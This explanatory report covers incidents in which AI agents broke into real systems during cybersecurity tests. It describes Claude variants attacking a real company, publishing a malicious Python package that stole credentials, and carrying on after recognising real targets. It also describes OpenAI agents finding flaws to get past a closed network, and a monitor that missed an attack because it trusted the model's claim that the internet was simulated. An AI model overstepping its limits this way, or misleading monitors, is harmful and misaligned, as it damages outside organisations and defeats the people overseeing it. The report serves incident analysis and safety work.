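OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The review missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

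All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside company. Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
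| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious Python package, which 15 real systems installed | Decided it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

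One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. When a trusted program there installed Mythos 5's package, Claude's code ran and stole credentials, which Claude then used to enter the company's database.

These agents worked alone and didn't have to break out of anything, whereas OpenAI's agents found new flaws and cooperated to get past a closed network. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first hadn't noticed anything.

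Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it read the model's reasoning and treated as true the claim that the internet was simulated, which shows that a monitor isn't fully independent of a model when it relies on that model's account of events.

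Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident did not involve a failed network boundary.

Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. Google confirmed a similar case, which The Indian Express reported in September 2026 under the headline "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI".

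### Configuration or model behaviour

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of its incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe.

It based the new view partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might cause harm but usually kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All three ran in the same configuration, so the difference must come from the models. Those rates may not carry over to real systems, because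 the newer models always said before doing harm that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

Commentators disagree in a similar way about OpenAI. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. The case for that view is strong, because OpenAI shared one credential among many agents, left a test running after an alert and put the same proxy back in the same place. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, puts more weight on the agents' behaviour. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one.

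Configuration explains more of what happened at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A closed connection would have prevented all four incidents at Anthropic, but OpenAI's connection was closed, and its agents got through by finding flaws that JFrog didn't know about. Better configuration could have made this much harder, but OpenAI would still have had models that attacked another company's servers when they couldn't finish a test. An operator can change a firewall today but can't be sure of changing a model's behaviour, so it makes sense to start with the firewall, even for someone who considers the model the deeper problem.

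Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that also got out of control.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound traffic from its research sandboxes and required all of them to use small virtual machines. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the research model.

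OpenAI's longer-term plan addresses the shared weak point. High-risk tasks are no longer allowed any route to the open internet, including through other services, though some can use a store of saved web content. Two sets of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster, are supposed to enforce this. OpenAI is also regularly using its own models to attack its research systems, because a few unrelated changes can make a secure configuration insecure.

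Automatic monitors now read the agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for, and the people who received the alert in June decided to let the test continue. Under a new rule that addresses that mistake more directly, OpenAI expects the people on call to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.
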